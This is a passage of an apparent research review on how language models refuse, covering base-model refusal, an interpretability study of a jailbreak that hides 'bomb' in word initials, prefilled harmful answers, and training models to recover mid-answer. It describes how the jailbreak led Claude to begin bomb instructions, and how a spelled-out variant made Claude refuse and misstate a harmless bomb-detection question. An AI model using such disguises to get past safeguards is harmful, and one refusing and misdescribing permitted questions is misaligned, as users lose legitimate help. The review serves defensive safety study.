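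Their other evidence is that dictionaries (sets of learned features) trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features, as we would expect if refusal features arise in finetuning. But a dictionary can only learn features for things that come up in its training text, and Assistants refusing requests are presumably rare in pretraining data, so such a dictionary could miss refusal features that the model has. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary study, found this problem in a small Qwen chat model, where dictionaries trained on web text failed to capture the model's refusal direction in a few interpretable features, even though the direction was there.

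Comparing a model's features before and after finetuning can also mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that one popular tool for these comparisons may label a concept as new in the chat model when the base model already represents it through a different combination of features.

Base models provide more direct evidence. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. In two models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusal before and after finetuning. Finetuning seemed to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

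Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, reached a similar conclusion by searching for the parts of a model responsible for refusal. Their three base models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful queries. In each model they found a group of neurons, less than 1% of the total, without which the refusals stopped. When they finetuned Llama 3 8B for safety, the group changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next. No such group is the only refusal circuit in a model, since repeated searches of the same model found different groups that worked equally well but overlapped by only 26% on average.

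These results support the first half of Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis, that pretraining supplies much of the raw material, but they weaken the second. In at least some open models, finetuning does not have to build the link between harm and refusal from scratch. Recent pretraining data may include conversations with earlier chatbots, so some base models may have learned to refuse from the replies of assistants that other developers had already finetuned. Kissane and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

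## Why one jailbreak partly worked

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses at once when a user asks how to make a bomb. Lindsey and colleagues also tested a disguised version of the request, in which the first letters of four unrelated words spell "bomb" and the user asks how to make one. Claude wrote "BOMB" and gave one sentence of instructions, which named ingredients but no amounts. It then said that it could not provide details.

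In the attribution graph for the direct request, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with "make" to activate "make a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The refusal then follows the same steps as for the bleach and ammonia advertisement. The disguised request is for the same thing, so the researchers looked for where this chain failed.

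### Writing a word without recognising it

The graph for "BOMB" suggests that Claude had not worked out the hidden word before writing it. Some features take the first letter of one word and promote outputs that begin with B, while others promote outputs with an O or an M in the right place. These features work in parallel, each adding to the score of the output "BOMB". They don't combine into the concept of a bomb anywhere in the graph, so there is nothing to activate the harmful-request features.

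Claude's spelling mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always got the first three letters right but got the ending wrong about 10% of the time. A model that had already put the whole word together internally would be unlikely to misspell it so often. Oddly, the features for the final B did not raise the score of "BOMB" in the graph.

Once Claude has written "BOMB", the word is part of the text it reads when choosing the next token. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions then become active, but Claude still doesn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that it has identified the topic without connecting it to the request. The "make a bomb" features become active only when Claude restates the request in its own words, "To make a bomb". According to the graphs, it produces those words mainly by copying and following simple grammatical patterns, with no strong pathway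 towards a refusal.

The graphs can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive, because they include only active features. The researchers therefore used the direct request to look for features that might have been active. On the word "BOMB" they found two plausible candidates related to harm or refusal, at about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct request. Two others, on the tokens just before the reply, reached only about 2%. Claude therefore showed weak internal signs of harm.

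To test the hypothesis, the researchers activated one "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB", at ten times the level it reached later in the answer. The harmful-request features rose from 3% to 70% of their level on the direct request, and Claude refused immediately, with an 85% probability of continuing with "I". Features for bombs in general had a much weaker effect. Even at fifty times a reference activation, they raised the harmful-request features to only 22% and the probability of "I" to 6%. None of the strengths the researchers tried for these general features made refusal the most likely outcome.

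This contrast is the best evidence that Claude was missing the combination of "bomb" and "make" rather than the idea of a bomb. But a tenfold activation is far outside the normal range, so the experiment shows only that the missing concept can trigger a refusal. Its absence may not have been the only reason Claude complied.

Refusal signals are also weak when other disguises succeed. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested open models on harmful instructions reworded to look harmless. The refusal features were much less active than on the plainly worded instruction when the disguise worked, but about as active when the model still refused.

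### How much does grammar explain?

In its plain-language summary, Anthropic attributed Claude's answer partly to "a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms". On this account, once Claude has started a sentence, it has difficulty stopping because many of its features push it to finish, even after other features have detected a reason to refuse.

Grammar cannot explain why Claude initially failed to refuse. Its harmful-request features were barely active until it wrote "To make a bomb", so there was no refusal for grammar to delay. In the paper, Claude recognises the dangerous request partway through the sentence that gives the instructions, whereas the summary says it did so "well before" it managed to change course.

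The explanation is more plausible from that point on. The two "make a bomb" features were now roughly 80% as active as they were for the direct request, and the graph showed one pathway towards refusing and another towards finishing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues measured how likely Claude was to abandon the answer as it went on.

| Point in the answer | What Claude was likely to do |
|---|---|
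| Just after restating the request | About 5% chance of "I" and a refusal |
| One word later | Evades in about 30% of completions, for example by declining to give specifics |
| Once the list of ingredients has begun | More than 99% likely to continue the list at the points checked |
| After the full stop | "However" 59%, "I" 12%, "But" 12% |

The researchers call these numbers "broadly consistent" with the grammatical explanation, but the numbers don't separate the effect of grammar from other influences. Claude could evade the request mid-sentence, and it did so almost a third of the time one word after the restatement. Its chance of backing out fell sharply only once it had begun the list. Part of the 99% may reflect how predictable a familiar list is once it has started. The researchers also mention self-consistency, and the two explanations together fit the table better than grammar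 alone.

The outcome also depended on small details of the prompt. When the researchers replaced one of the four words with another that began with the same letter, Claude was very likely to refuse right after restating the request. The hidden word and the grammar of the answer stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference.

### What changes at the end of the sentence

In the graph for "However", harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and elsewhere. Some of the refusal features work against "However" because they promote a direct refusal beginning with "I". On this evidence, the new-sentence features might only affect how Claude words its refusal.

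Lindsey and colleagues checked this by setting the new-sentence features to zero. When they kept the attention patterns fixed, Claude mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly, with an 81% probability of beginning with "I". When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, Claude carried on with the instructions, and its most likely next word had a probability of 98%. The new-sentence features therefore help determine whether Claude refuses at all, largely by changing which earlier tokens it draws on. The graph missed this effect because it held attention fixed.

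The earlier failure probably also occurred in the attention layers. To combine "bomb" with "how to make", Claude has to bring together information from different tokens, which it does through attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Here too, the early refusal described above happened only when the researchers let the attention patterns change.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly closed this gap. They break down the score that determines how strongly a head at one position attends to another:

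score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the position it may attend to, and W holds the head's learned weights. A large positive term means this pair of features draws the head's attention to the second position. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, for instance, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features drew attention to the right option.

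In principle, the same calculation could show which pair of features normally links "make" to "bomb" and why that pair failed to do so here. Kamath and colleagues applied it to repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and true or false statements, but not to the jailbreak. The method is also limited because the formula explains a head's score for only one position at a time, while the head's attention depends on how the scores of different positions compare.

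### A jailbreak that made Claude refuse too much

In April 2025, Anthropic published a preliminary note by Chen and Lindsey, *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, about a prompt they had left out of the paper. The prompt spelled "bomb" as four separate letters and asked how to make one. They expected Claude to refuse, but to come closer to complying than it did with the direct request.

Claude refused, and at first the graph looked familiar. Claude assembled the letters, which activated features for bombs and then for harmful requests, leading to the word "I". But Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed very little. In the original account, Claude would comply if it recognised the topic of bombs but not the request to make one. Here it refused, apparently without relying on that distinction.

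Replacing "make" with "detect" left the refusal in place, as expected if "make" hardly mattered. Yet a question about detecting bombs is harmless, and Claude answers it when "bomb" is spelled normally. Claude also answered it when the word was hidden in the initials of the four words. Spelling the word out therefore made Claude more likely to refuse than the ordinary question did.

Claude also misdescribed the harmless question when refusing it, saying that it does not give advice about "creating" explosives or weapons, which the user had not asked for. In the graph for "creating", the concept of a bomb combined with features for naming something the Assistant would refuse to do. Chen and Lindsey concluded that the tendency to stay coherent affects refusals as well as harmful answers. Once Claude has begun a refusal, it tends to finish the sentence with something it would refuse to do, just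 as it had tended to finish its instructions after starting them.

They tested this by suppressing two groups of features at −10×. With the features for saying "bomb" suppressed, Claude refused to help identify or detect specific people or groups. With the features for the Assistant refusing suppressed, the sentence ended with "bomb detection", which is what the user had asked about. The second result suggests that Claude had the correct topic available and that the refusal pushed it towards the wrong one.

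None of this explains why the refusal began. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the ordinary question about detecting bombs, which Claude answered. Chen and Lindsey traced the earliest harmful-request features back mostly to error nodes. They speculated that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks Claude had learned in training to refuse, but they found no direct evidence, such as a feature for obscured text.

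The note complicates the first account but doesn't overturn it. The intervention is still evidence that the "make a bomb" features matter when the word is hidden in initials. But Claude can evidently refuse without those features, so failing to connect "bomb" with "make" is not enough to explain why it complied. Some other route to refusal must also have stayed inactive.

Chen and Lindsey also found that some feature labels were less reliable than they seemed. Judging from the public examples, one feature seemed to be specifically about making bombs, but it was at least as active on usernames containing "bomb" and on a bomb emoji. If the examples are too narrow, a general bomb feature can look like a bomb-making feature, and the original explanation depends on telling the two apart.

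### Safety training and the first few tokens

Claude's difficulty in changing course fits an earlier finding about other models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared finetuned Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base versions. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The researchers called this shallow safety alignment.

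They also showed that a reply is much less likely to be harmful if it begins with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent many harmful replies just by making them start one.

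Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would settle for this. Their term "autoregressive consistency" means a model's tendency to carry on in the way its text has begun. If the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction, which determines how much training can change it, has a size below

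C√(2ε)

where C is a constant. The more predictable the rest of the refusal is, the less training changes it, and most of the learning happens at the start. The assumption holds only loosely in real models. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, well short of certainty.

The account fits Claude's response to the disguised request fairly well. Claude had to begin with the hidden word to solve the puzzle, so it had already passed the point where refusals normally start. But its training must have had some effect beyond the opening, because Claude stopped after one sentence, and a purely shallow model would have kept going.

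### Training models to recover

Because a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on only 256 examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, alongside ordinary harmless instructions. The training reduced the share of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first forty were. The model's general helpfulness barely changed.

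Lyu and colleagues argue that a model should be able to recover at any point, not only near the start. They trained the same Llama model to return to a refusal at the points in a harmful text where it was most likely to continue. With 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text in the middle of an answer, it gave harmful replies 3–6% of the time, compared with 18–34% for a model trained only on bad starts. When the harmful text came at the start, the new training did no better.

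*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far into an answer training suppresses unsafe tokens. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training on preferred and rejected answers, and 9.0 with a staged training method.

Harmful answers become harder to stop as they get longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once 100 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. When they inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the Assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, the refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens and without further training. In open models, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy using the internal activity at those inserted tokens. Activity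 at the last token of the answer was much less informative.

That result may help explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the disguised request. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the model's harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between a request and the reply. With the hidden initials, Claude reached those line breaks before it had written "BOMB", and those features were barely active. Repeating the turn marker after the word had appeared might let them activate then.

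Models that reason at length before answering can also go wrong in that reasoning. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to find the first unsafe point in a model's reasoning, cut the text there and train the model to recover from that point. They reward the model for answering harmful requests safely and harmless ones without refusing. The training examples come from the model's current mistakes, so they change as it improves. They report that this makes models more robust, especially against kinds of jailbreak absent from training. The method is also closer to what happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote the opening of its harmful answer itself.

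Most of this work can't separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when the model writes it, because most models write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in tokens throughout an answer over several steps, so researchers can vary position and timing independently. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that both matter. Tokens that such a model commits to early influence whether the answer is safe, even when they appear later in the text.
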